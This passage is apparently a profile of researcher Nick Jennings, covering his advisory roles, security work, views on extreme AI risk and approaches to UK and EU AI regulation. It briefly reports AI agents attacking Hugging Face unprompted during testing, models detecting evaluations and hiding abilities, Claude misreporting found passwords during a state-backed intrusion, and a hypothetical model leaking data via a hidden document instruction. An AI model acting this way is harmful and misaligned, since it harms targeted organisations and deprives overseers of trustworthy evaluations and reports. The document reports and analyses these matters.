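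Jennings is in the other group, the senior advisers, who are leading researchers and do not represent governments. They review a full draft at the same time as the panel, companies and civil-society organisations. The writers consider their comments and make the changes they think appropriate, so a senior adviser is more like a peer reviewer than an author.

Jennings appears as a senior adviser in every edition so far:

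- the interim report of May 2024, Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*
- the first full report, of January 2025
- the first key update, of October 2025, on capabilities and their implications for risk, to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)
- the second key update, of November 2025, on safeguards and risk management, to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025)
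- the second full report, of February 2026

This does not mean he endorses the text. The disclaimers in the 2024 and 2025 editions state that the report does not represent the views of any particular individual in the writing or advisory groups, and the 2026 edition says it does not "necessarily" do so. Contributors to the first two editions also wrote that they still disagreed on major questions. The senior advisers in 2026 are unlikely to have all agreed with every judgement about extreme risk, since they included both Stuart Russell, who warns that AI could kill everyone, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that people should think of AI as a normal technology.

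In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues treated agents as a growing source of risk, warning that people have less chance to step in before a mistake does harm when agents act on their own. They judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to cause a lasting loss of human control, but were improving at relevant skills such as working autonomously. They also found that models were increasingly able to tell when they were being tested, which could hide dangerous abilities from developers.

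Groups of agents, Jennings's main concern, are less prominent in the edition. It has eight chapters on particular risks, including cyberattacks, unreliability and loss of control, but none is specifically about interaction between agents. It also came out five months before the Hugging Face incident. Jennings's essays therefore add to the report he advised on, and he may have had more to say on the subject than it had room for.

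### The open letters

Researchers have also expressed their views on AI risk in open letters. A 2015 letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. In March 2023, a letter whose signatories included Bengio and Elon Musk asked for a pause on AI models more advanced than GPT-4, as Pursuit's *AI apocalypse or overblown hype?* recounts. Two months later, academics and technology executives signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

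It is unconfirmed whether Jennings signed any of these letters, and a missing signature would prove nothing about his views. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, for example, explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical research on AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. A month earlier, he had published an article on why he did not sign a letter from fellow winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. People may agree with a letter's concern but dislike its wording or its remedy, and some are never invited to sign.

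Jennings's own statements are better evidence. The call for a pause fits poorly with his September 2026 article, which asks for caution rather than a halt. The statement on extinction would fit his views better, because it did not ask anyone to stop work and a person could sign it while thinking extinction unlikely. His support for banning some uses of AI would be compatible with a ban on certain weapons, but we can't tell from it which weapons he would include.

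### Does he underrate extreme risk?

The case against Jennings starts from the size of the possible loss. Gowers estimates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, because over eight billion people are alive. On this reasoning, a small probability of extinction justifies a large effort, even if few researchers expect it to happen. The surveys also suggest that many researchers do not think the probability is very small.

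Russell makes a related argument by comparing AI with nuclear power. According to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026), he said European nuclear plants must keep the risk of failure below one in ten million a year, while some AI companies put the risk of extinction from their technology at 10 to 20 per cent. He said engineers at these companies had privately given him figures of 60 or 70 per cent, and concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

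His multiplier can't be right on these figures, because ten million times a risk of one in ten million is a certainty. He also compares an annual limit with a total risk, and the engineers he spoke to may not be typical. Even so, a 10 per cent risk spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5 per cent a year, which is still some 50,000 times the nuclear limit. The weak point is the 10 per cent figure, because nobody has data on extinction comparable to the data on parts and past accidents that engineers can use to estimate a reactor's failure rate.

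A more awkward objection to Jennings's dismissal of the worst outcomes comes from his own work. He argues for better research on the grounds that the behaviour of large groups of agents is inherently hard to predict. If so, it is also hard to be confident that they will not cause a catastrophe. The events of July 2026 support this objection. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to The Straits Times' *When AI agents go rogue, who’s to blame?*.

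Jennings could reply by pointing out that he has never said AI is safe. Even in the interview where he complained of hysteria, he said people urgently needed to work out how to progress responsibly, and he has since asked people to consider the long-term impact. He could also argue that fear of a single all-powerful machine distracts from the systems people are actually building, and that studying how agents interact would reduce the danger whether the worst outcome is a market crash or something far worse.

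Other researchers take a similar position without dismissing the worst case. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who spoke on the same panel as Russell, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years", but that people had to work on AI's weaknesses now or it would be too late. Jennings could adopt this view and keep most of his argument.

The reply gives a good answer about what to do next, since researchers who disagree about extinction can still agree to study groups of agents. It is weaker on how fast to go. Companies can launch thousands of agents in a day, but research on how agents interact may take decades, and Jennings himself found the necessary theory missing in 2000. Continuing carefully while the research catches up makes sense if the chance of disaster is tiny, but the case for slowing down until it does is much stronger if the chance is anywhere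 near the surveys' 5 per cent. Jennings's call for caution doesn't settle which to do.

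## What has he done and said on national security?

Jennings led a research project that the defence company BAE Systems helped fund, advised the government on security science for about five years, and has since advised companies that sell cyber-security products. Much of the government work is secret, and his public remarks on security are short and scattered. The most important, a warning that attackers were already using generative AI to build better cyberattacks, has held up well. He has no known public position on autonomous weapons.

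### The government post

Jennings was the UK's first chief scientific adviser for national security. Most government departments already had a chief scientific adviser, often a senior academic who advises on many sciences. He told Archives of IT that the security organisations employed a fair number of scientists, but that they rarely talked to each other and had no senior coordinator. He said the organisations were good at urgent problems, such as disrupting a terrorist group, but "long-term" could mean next month. He set up a science function to prepare for problems further ahead.

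GOV.UK confirms that he held the post from 2010 to 2015 but doesn't give the months. He recalls serving about three years under each of two Government Chief Scientific Advisers: Sir John Beddington, who appointed him, and Sir Mark Walport. That adds up to about six years, so he either served for nearly all of both 2010 and 2015 or was rounding up.

Some of the work was in fields he knew, such as cyber-security and analysing large amounts of data. He had to learn about others, including home-made explosives and why people turn to terrorism. He also found that officials cared only about what they could use his research for, not where he had published it.

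The fullest public description of the job is *Building the S&T Edge*, written evidence that the adviser's office gave to Parliament under Jennings's successor, Anthony Finkelstein. Finkelstein ran research programmes for the security organisations, advised their leaders on strategy, worked with other departments' scientific advisers, and did "sensitive work" in the UK and abroad. He sat on the organisations' boards and met their heads regularly. Outside scientists helped him judge the quality of the research.

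The job may have been smaller when Jennings held it, since he had to build it from nothing. The National Cyber Security Centre, one of the organisations in Finkelstein's evidence, did not open until 2016. The present holder, Danielle George, began a three-year term in April 2025. The head of the intelligence agency GCHQ announced her appointment, according to techUK's *GCHQ appoints new Chief Scientific Advisor for National Security* (2025), and she also belongs to the Government Chief Scientific Adviser's team.

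Jennings's recommendations, including any about AI, are secret, and so is whether anyone followed them. For example, the government published a cyber-security strategy in 2011, but his title is no evidence that he shaped it. In 2016 the Queen made him a Companion of the Order of the Bath for services to computer science and national security science, which shows that the government valued his work but doesn't reveal what he did.

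### ALADDIN: disaster research with a defence company

ALADDIN, short for Autonomous Learning Agents for Decentralised Data and Information Networks, was the first large project Jennings led. It ran from October 2005 to March 2011, according to the University of Southampton, so it overlapped with his government post by at least three months. BAE Systems and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body, jointly paid the £5.5 million cost. Southampton worked on the project with Imperial College London and the universities of Oxford and Bristol.

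ALADDIN followed a smaller project called Argus, whose partners included BAE, Rolls-Royce and the defence company QinetiQ. They wanted agents that could help with wide-area surveillance, air-traffic control and the servicing of aircraft engines, according to Excell's *Organised chaos*, an article in The Engineer. ALADDIN was about ten times larger and focused on disasters. Jennings told Archives of IT that the subject was important in itself and resembled the uses BAE could see for the technology.

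*The ALADDIN Project*, a paper Jennings co-wrote with Adams, Field and colleagues, argued that the usual way of managing an emergency would be too slow in a large disaster. All the information goes to a control room, which works out what is happening and gives orders, so everything has to pass through a few points. In a fully decentralised system, each agent senses, decides and acts for itself, and exchanges messages directly with any other agent it can reach. Such a system can keep working when a control room fails, but it is harder to keep the agents' information consistent.

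The researchers also considered two designs between these extremes. One had separate networks for sensing and making decisions, neither with a central controller. The other let police, fire and ambulance agents do more of the sensing and decision-making, but limited communication between services.

An agent that decides for itself has to cope with missing or faulty readings. ALADDIN filled gaps with a statistical method called a Gaussian process, which estimates a missing value and its likely error from earlier readings and other sensors. If one tide gauge on the south coast stopped working, the program could estimate the water level from that gauge's record and a second gauge nearby. A different method estimated how far to trust each sensor, so that one broken thermometer did not hide a spreading fire.

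The agents also had to share scarce equipment, which they could do by auction. Suppose agents for the police and fire services bid for a helicopter from a budget of points. The police agent bids 60 and the fire agent bids 80. In a Vickrey auction, which Jennings's group studied, the fire agent wins but pays only the police agent's bid of 60. Neither agent gains by misstating what the helicopter is worth to it, because its own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays. If several helicopters are sold in separate auctions at once, an agent that needs only one could win more than one by bidding honestly in each, so the group worked out better strategies for that case.

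Forming teams was harder because ten vehicles can split into teams in 115,975 ways, and 20 vehicles in more than 51 trillion, so no program can check every possibility during an emergency. The group's algorithm searched for a good division and gave a guarantee of its quality. Adams and colleagues reported that the algorithm was several orders of magnitude better than the best existing method, and used it to assign ambulances in a simulated city.

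They built three demonstrations, none of which involved a real emergency. The first collected readings from real weather sensors along the south coast of England. The second simulated the evacuation of a tall building, using a real network of sensors and small lights in place of a fire. The third extended RoboCup Rescue, a simulator that other researchers developed after the 1995 Kobe earthquake, and tested how agents coped with faulty sensors or stranded vehicles.

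Jennings was optimistic about practical use. According to the University of Southampton's *Computerised agents to cope with disasters* (2008), he told Excell that the simpler tools were "just a couple of years away" and thought the fire service was a likely customer. The team also planned to adapt its software for emergency planners at Hampshire County Council. The clearest case of field use came later, when Rescue Global tried tools from the follow-on project, ORCHID, in Nepal.

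Jennings had terrorism in mind as well as earthquakes. He suggested to Excell that such a system could have recognised that the London bombings of 7 July 2005 were connected and helped decide where to send each emergency service. Three of the bombs went off on Underground trains within about a minute, and the fourth on a bus almost an hour later, so there would have been some time to act on a warning. But ALADDIN never tested this, and a program that linked unrelated incidents could send crews to the wrong place.

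BAE Systems (2010) announced the project's results in November 2010 and said it would use them to improve combat management systems, control groups of drones and detect terrorist threats from social media. The project had also produced eight patents, in areas including "weapon-threat assignment", which means deciding which weapon to use against which threat. This resembles assigning ambulances to casualties, and a method for one may suit the other. BAE did not name the inventors, so the patents do not show that Jennings himself worked on weapons.

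### What is his view of autonomous weapons?

An autonomous weapon, once switched on, can choose and attack a target without a person approving the attack. *Stop Killer Robots in UK Universities* (Griffiths, Andrés Sánchez and colleagues, 2022), a report for a campaign against such weapons, identified 65 research programmes at 13 British institutions that might contribute to them, even indirectly. The institutions included Southampton and Imperial, two of Jennings's former employers.

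The campaigners gave their higher risk rating to research meant for weapons, targeting or military tactics such as swarming. Research with both civilian and military uses could receive a medium rating if nothing prevented its use in weapons. ALADDIN ended ten years before the campaigners began work, but it would probably have rated at least medium by these standards. The ratings are the campaigners' judgements from public information, and Griffiths and colleagues wrote that they were not suggesting every project was directly contributing to autonomous weapons at the time.

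Jennings's general views do not show where he stands on autonomous weapons. He wants people to work alongside agents, which suggests he would want a person involved in any decision to use force. But in the human-agent collectives he helped to design, agents sometimes take the lead, and he may think that is acceptable when a ship has seconds to stop a missile. The British government's position is similarly open to interpretation. In 2022 it said it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any, and it promised "context-appropriate" human involvement in the systems it used. It also opposed a new treaty as premature.

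Jennings gave evidence to MPs on 24 May 2016 as a member of a Royal Society group on machine learning. Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, asked about public hostility to autonomous weapons, but another witness, Philip Nelson, answered. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) records the exchange.

Asked whether engineers can guarantee what software will do, Jennings said they can often prove that a program has certain safety and liveness properties if it does not change. A safety property means that something bad never happens, for example that a drone never enters the airspace above a hospital. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, such as the drone returning to base. When a program keeps learning, he said, "we do not really know how to do" this in general. A proof about the drone may not cover what it learns later.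 This would be a strong reason for caution about a weapon that learns in use, though he was not discussing weapons.

He was much less cautious about the distant future. Another MP, Graham Stringer, asked whether AI might get out of control as it does in the film *Terminator*. Jennings replied that nobody in the room would be troubled by that in their lifetime, because nobody knew how to build such a system. If he meant a self-aware machine that sets out to destroy humanity, nothing has yet proved him wrong. But Stringer had also asked more broadly about AI and robots getting out of control, and ten years later the agents in the Hugging Face incident got out of control on a small scale. It is hard to justify a confident prediction about a whole lifetime when the field changes this fast.

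### Too much data for the analysts

Jennings also told the committee that government wanted AI because departments were collecting ever more data from many sources, and the number of analysts was not going to grow to match. He said computers would have to do much more of the work. He was speaking about government in general, but the problem is familiar in intelligence work.

Suppose a program screens a million messages, ten of which concern a real plot. It catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every hundred innocent messages. Analysts then have about 10,000 messages to read instead of a million, but only nine of them concern the plot. A department that acted on every alert without checking would be wrong more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

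This supports Jennings's view that AI should work with people rather than replace them. In 2020 he described AI as a useful "challenger" or "checker" for human decisions, giving the example of a person and a machine both examining cancer scans. The comparison works less well for intelligence analysis, because a hospital can usually find out later whether a patient had cancer, but an analyst may never learn whether a message was innocent. That makes it harder to tell whether to believe the analyst or the machine when they disagree.

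### Does AI make cyberattacks better?

In the undated Royal Academy of Engineering interview, Jennings said, without giving an example, that attackers were already using generative AI "to construct better attacks" and that this made essential digital systems more vulnerable.

The first part was true almost from the start. In January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT was released, the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were using it to write malicious software. A year later, the National Cyber Security Centre judged that attackers of every kind, from states to unskilled criminals, were using AI to some extent.

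The evidence for the second part was weaker. Check Point described the early software as basic. In February 2024 OpenAI closed accounts that it linked to five groups working for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had used its models for tasks such as research, fixing code and drafting deceptive emails, and OpenAI thought the models gave them little beyond what ordinary tools offered. So "better" was fair if Jennings meant quicker preparation or more convincing emails, but too strong if he meant new kinds of attack.

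The evidence was much stronger by late 2025. In November Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that a group it believed was working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions in each attack. Only a few attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes wrongly reported that it had found working passwords.

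Those figures are Anthropic's own, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little for them to check the claims. The company also sells AI for cyber-defence, so a frightening report might help its sales. But it was also admitting that attackers had misused its product.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, give a more controlled measure. The institute reported in December 2025 that leading models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026 it published results for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network. The model was the first to finish the whole attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

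Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate. Three successes would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But an attacker can keep trying. With a 30 per cent chance each time, an attacker has about an 83 per cent chance (1 − 0.7^5) of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the result is a better guide to the danger for poorly protected organisations than for a bank or an intelligence agency.

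Jennings was therefore right about the direction, and the evidence for his claim is much stronger now than when he made it. But his explanation turned out to be too narrow. He spoke of individuals who use powerful technology for "nefarious purposes", which describes the group Anthropic caught. But at Hugging Face, the agents attacked a company without anyone asking them to.

He also said that digital systems are more vulnerable overall, which is less certain. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Large companies with skilled staff may gain more from this than attackers do, but a small hospital that takes months to install an update probably won't.

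### His ties to companies

Several companies Jennings has advised sell security or defence products. Loughborough University's *Register of Interests* (2026), which he signed on 6 July 2026, lists his current interests, and others appear in earlier biographies and interviews.

| Company | Business | What is public about the tie |
|---|---|---|
| Aerogility | Software agents that plan aircraft maintenance | He had worked with it for nearly 20 years by 2020; a current interest in July 2026 |
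| Crossword Cybersecurity | Turns university research into security products | Adviser in March 2020; not on the 2026 register |
| Darktrace | AI that protects computer networks | Adviser in March 2020; not on the 2026 register |
| Rebellion Defence | Defence technology | On an undated university profile; not on the 2026 register |
| Reliance Cyber Science | Cyber-security | Board adviser in July 2026 |

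He also sits on the boards of Sentient Sports and TransHumanity. Loughborough University's undated profile still names Darktrace and Rebellion Defence, but the register does not, which suggests that those ties had ended by July 2026. It does not show when they ended. The register lists no paid employment outside the university and does not give start dates or the sizes of shareholdings.

Jennings's link with Darktrace goes back to his government work. He told Archives of IT that he knew several of its founders from the national security community, and that many people from the more technical areas of that community went on to form the company. He said it would not have been appropriate to work directly with them while he was in office. In March 2020, more than four years after his term ended, he called the collaboration recent.

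Of these companies, Rebellion Defence is the closest to the debate about weapons. Its head of applied research, Daniel Clarke, gave evidence on autonomous weapons to a group of MPs and peers, as APPG AI's *Artificial Intelligence, National Security & Defence* (2023) records. Clarke's evidence does not show what Jennings thinks or what he did for the company.

An interest of this kind is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. A company that sells AI to protect networks benefits when customers believe that AI is making attacks worse. If Jennings was advising one when he spoke to the Royal Academy of Engineering, he had a reason to stress the danger. His claim should be checked against evidence from people without the same interest, and the AI Security Institute's tests support it. His praise for ALADDIN should be checked too. He said in BAE's announcement that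 the project had "set a new standard", but he led the project and BAE funded it, so praise was to be expected. Papers and patents are weaker support for that claim than a system in regular use would be.

Some of his statements go against his commercial interests as an adviser to AI companies. In the 2020 interview where he praised Darktrace, he also complained that people with difficult problems expected AI to solve them by magic, and predicted that they would be "hugely disappointed".

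## How does he think AI should be regulated?

Jennings wants governments to regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology. Hospitals, banks and schools would each follow rules suited to their own risks. A few principles would apply to all of them, and there would eventually be international agreement. The UK adopted a similar plan in 2023, with advice from a council on which Jennings sat. The European Union regulates uses too, but it also puts legal duties on companies that make general-purpose models. By late 2026 British ministers were considering some powers of that kind.

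### His argument, step by step

A law can take years to write and pass, while AI changes within months, so rules aimed at one kind of system may be out of date when they take effect. Rules about how AI is used should last longer. For example, a law requiring lenders to check that borrowers can afford their mortgages applies whether the lender uses a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model.

The second step in his argument is that risks differ between sectors. In an undated interview with the Royal Academy of Engineering, Jennings said this made "domain-specific regulation" more sensible than one set of rules for everything. A model that harmlessly invents a detail in a bedtime story could kill someone if it invented a dose in a hospital letter, and a health regulator already knows what to ask about doses.

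He takes the same view of students' use of ChatGPT. He would be disappointed if they didn't get help from it with assignments, but he thinks they should not hand in its answers unaltered. A ban on ChatGPT would stop the good use along with the bad.

The third step is to apply some broad principles in every sector. The most important to Jennings are legal responsibility, so that somebody has to answer for what an AI system does, and openness about its training data. Openness could help a hospital check whether a diagnostic program was trained on data from patients like its own.

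Finally, he wants countries to agree on rules, because a company can train a model in one country, run it in a second and sell it in a third.

Jennings told the Academy that governments should avoid regulating "too hard and too early" but should not wait "until the horse has bolted". Few people would disagree, but he didn't say how to tell when a rule is too early. He also warned against regulating something without understanding it well, and said developers should not be the only ones to decide how people interact with AI.

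### AI exceptionalism

Jennings uses the term "AI exceptionalism" for treating a problem as unique to AI when other software has it too. His example is bias, which he says is just as undesirable in ordinary software, although people rarely raise it there.

Suppose a lender's spreadsheet deducts 20 points from anyone who has lived at their address for less than three years. This penalizes many young people and recent immigrants who could repay a loan. A machine-learning system trained on the lender's past decisions might learn the same rule without anyone writing it down. The rejected applicants suffer equally in both cases, so a law that covered only machine learning would make little sense.

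Horizon, conventional accounting software used in British post offices, showed shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters in cases that relied on its figures. A rule that courts must not simply trust a computer's output would have helped the sub-postmasters, and would be just as useful for AI.

The argument works less well for other problems. An investigator can find the 20-point deduction by reading the spreadsheet, but a model's bias may not be in any single line. As Jennings told MPs in 2016, engineers generally can't prove that a program is safe if it keeps learning. Agents can also take actions that nobody requested. These differences don't always require a separate law, but rules written for ordinary software may not be enough.

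### What the EU asks of model makers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly regulates uses. It bans some, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and classes others as high-risk, including systems that decide who gets a job or a loan. Jennings could accept much of this, since he also thinks some uses should be off limits. But the Act also regulates general-purpose models directly, whatever their customers do with them. Since 2 August 2025, a company that puts a new one on the EU market has had to:

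- keep technical documentation and give it to regulators on request
- give information to businesses that build products on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content used for training

Free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they are among the most powerful.

The public summary comes close to the openness Jennings wants. Companies have to describe their main sources of data, including the websites they used most, but they don't have to list every work. A novelist could find out that a company had copied a certain website without learning whether her book was part of the data.

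A private member's bill in the UK would require programs that collect material from websites to declare who operates them and whether the material is for purposes such as AI training. Website owners could then block them or ask for payment, as the Press Gazette's *Guardian and Sun agree on ban for deceptive AI bots* explains. The heads of eight national newspapers support the bill, and they would benefit from those payments.

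Makers of the most powerful models have more duties under the EU Act. They must test the models, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate is:

training calculations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the fragments of text the model learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10^24 calculations, just below the threshold. With 120 billion parameters, it would take 1.08 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, although the two models might have almost the same abilities. A company can also make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each answer, without adding to the training total.

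This supports Jennings's first step, because a fixed threshold will probably become a worse guide to risk. To address this, the Act lets the European Commission change the threshold or add a model that falls below it.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order its maker to fix a problem, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

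The Act's history is awkward for Jennings, though. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by use. ChatGPT came out 19 months later and did not fit these categories because it had no single use, so lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models. Rules about uses can therefore go out of date too, at least when a new product has many uses.

### The case for regulating models

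The main argument for regulating models is that one model can serve every sector. Suppose hospitals, banks, schools and law firms all use a model that reveals confidential information whenever someone hides a certain instruction in a document. If regulators had power only over their own sectors, each would have to discover the fault separately, and could then only tell the organisations it supervises to stop using the model. A regulator with power over the developer could have the fault corrected once for everyone.

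Some users also fall outside any regulated sector. Verdict's *Faculty CEO makes a business case for nuance in regulating AI* gives the example of a criminal who gets hold of a model before its developer has trained it to refuse dangerous requests. Marc Warner, chief executive of the British AI company Faculty, calls the lack of rules for such models a gap in the sector approach. He sat on the government's AI Council with Jennings, so members of the same body could reach different conclusions.

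Rules about how AI is used deal mainly with deployment, but some harm can happen before a model has any customers. OpenAI was still testing its agents when they attacked Hugging Face, so rules for banks or hospitals would not have applied. Soon after OpenAI's board turmoil in late 2023, researchers writing for Lawfare traced many of the challenges to both the development and the deployment of the most capable general models.

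Jennings could reply that testing a model cannot show how it will behave in every hospital or bank, and that most people will encounter AI in everyday services. An expert interviewed in Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Expert* thinks policymakers focus disproportionately on the most advanced models and should give more attention to finance, healthcare, employment and education. But the expert also says catastrophic risk deserves serious attention, and that governments can deal with both.

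He has another reply, based on his own research. A model that passes every test may still take part in a harmful group of agents, so rules for single models can miss the problem he cares about most. This is a good reason not to rely on those rules alone, but it doesn't show that they are unnecessary. It would be sensible to make developers responsible for faults that only they can fix, and to leave decisions about particular uses to sector regulators. His principle of legal responsibility is broad enough to allow this.

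### The AI Council and the institute

Jennings complains that technology companies have too much influence over AI policy in the UK. In his account, the Bletchley summit and an AI Safety Institute driven by a few individuals replaced the independent AI Council. He was a member of the Council from its early days until it closed, so he knows about the change first-hand and has some reason to regret it.

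The UK government set up the AI Council in 2019 to advise it on AI and promote the technology's adoption. According to the government notice *AI Council* (7 July 2023), the Council advised on national security, defence, data ethics, skills and regulation. It contributed to the National AI Strategy and the March 2023 white paper on AI regulation.

The white paper left regulation to existing regulators, who were to apply five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way to challenge decisions. This closely resembles Jennings's plan. But he belonged to a body that advised on the paper, so the resemblance is not independent support for his view.

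The Council met for the last time on 21 June 2023. The official reason for closing it was that members' terms, which could last up to three years, were ending. That doesn't fully explain the decision, since the government could have appointed new members. In *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, the minister Paul Scully (2023) said a wider group of advisers would bring more diverse views, and the government invited the Council's members to join it. At the last meeting, which Jennings attended, members asked that the new arrangement provide "critical challenge" and a range of viewpoints, according to the AI Council (2023) minutes.

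The order of events fits his account. The summit was in November 2023, a little over four months after the Council's last meeting, and the government launched the institute at the same time. The institute grew out of a taskforce chaired by Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Matt Clifford, who co-founded a company that invests in start-ups, was the Prime Minister's representative for the summit. It is fair to say that a few people, some with business backgrounds, had a large part in this.

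In 2023 the government closed another advisory board, at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The board had studied existing uses of AI, such as predicting welfare fraud. The news site The Record reported that the government did not announce the closure publicly, and that critics thought Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, was paying more attention to entrepreneurs' fears about human extinction. Their criticism gives Jennings's complaint some support.

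The contrast with the Council is weaker than he suggests, because companies were well represented there too. Its original members included a co-founder of DeepMind, now part of Google, and a director at Amazon, as ITPro's *Expert appointments boost government's AI Council* shows. Later members came from DeepMind, BT, Mastercard and Faculty. They served as individuals, not on behalf of their employers, according to the UK government's *AI Council* web page. But one of the Council's aims was "tackling negative perceptions" of AI, which would have suited the companies.

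The few individuals also had to answer questions in public. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee questioned Hogarth in September 2023 for its *Large language models* (2023). Neil Lawrence, a former member of the AI Council, was also a witness at that session. MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned Clifford a week after the summit for the committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023).

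Outside experts still advise the government. The Government Digital Service's *GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* describes a group with an independent chair and 14 external members, which challenges the government on its own AI products. The panel's job is narrower than the Council's, so it only partly replaces the Council. The scientific report that followed the summit, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety*, drew on a much wider group, with panel members from countries including Saudi Arabia, Singapore, Spain and Ukraine.

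The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is now a public body that researches AI risks and tests the most powerful models before release. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also advises ministers, and on 29 November it wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to warn that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

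Public money and government scientists make the institute less dependent on companies, but they don't give it a right to see companies' models. It relies on voluntary cooperation, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A developer could delay or refuse access. This reliance is better evidence for Jennings's complaint about influence than the membership of any committee, and the remedy would be a legal power to inspect models. That power would regulate developers directly, which goes beyond his emphasis on uses.

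### The UK position in late 2026

By early December 2026 the UK had no general AI law, and the government had not announced a bill to create one. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in October that ministers would "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, the political journalist Evie Breese (2026) wrote that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should cover.

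The government chose to add AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament and sets security rules for essential services such as energy, water and health. On 19 October, it tabled an amendment to help it understand AI-related cyber incidents and stop them from recurring. Much of the detail will come in later regulations, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

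Critics disagree about whether the amendment is too strong or too weak. Elle Smith wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026) that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require them to test their models and punish those that refused. An American developer could come under the law if a British power company used its model.

Smith also feared that more rules would delay British access to new models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the US, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU. The UK had no general AI law, so such a law cannot explain the 7 per cent there. If the AI Act accounts for the whole difference between the UK and the EU, it affected about one release in 25. This is the kind of harm Jennings worries about when he warns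 against stifling innovation, but it is small.

In *Cyber security*, Jack Miller thought the bill did too little. He pointed out that its AI clause covers incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent, but that reporting a near miss would be voluntary at most. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller's company monitors AI agents, so it would probably gain from stricter rules.

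The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to go much further. It has called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, and for a regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could order independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training, block a model's release or suspend a service. The MPs listed ten gaps in existing safeguards, including inadequate legal liability, which is also one of Jennings's main concerns.

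Sector regulators have continued to work in the way he recommends. In November the financial regulators proposed guidance on cyber risk that would apply whatever technology a firm used. The guidance would explain existing duties without adding new rules, according to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). It would not cover British branches of overseas firms, so regulation can have gaps even within a single sector.

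On 30 November Burnham told MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI might improve itself without human control. He had earlier acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). This was a marked change. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, judged that AI had seemed "largely peripheral" to him when he took office in July.

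Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when the UK chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants countries to agree on four things, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
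- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and powerful systems stay out of the hands of people who would misuse them.

Jennings has long wanted international agreement, but the second and third aims cover developers and their models as well as how AI is used. The cyber bill was the only legislation in the announcement.

### A bad mortgage

In his September 2026 article, Jennings asks what rules AI agents should follow when they deal with each other, and who is responsible when the result is bad. One of his examples is a customer's agent negotiating a mortgage with a bank's agent. He doesn't say how the deal might go wrong, but here is one way it could.

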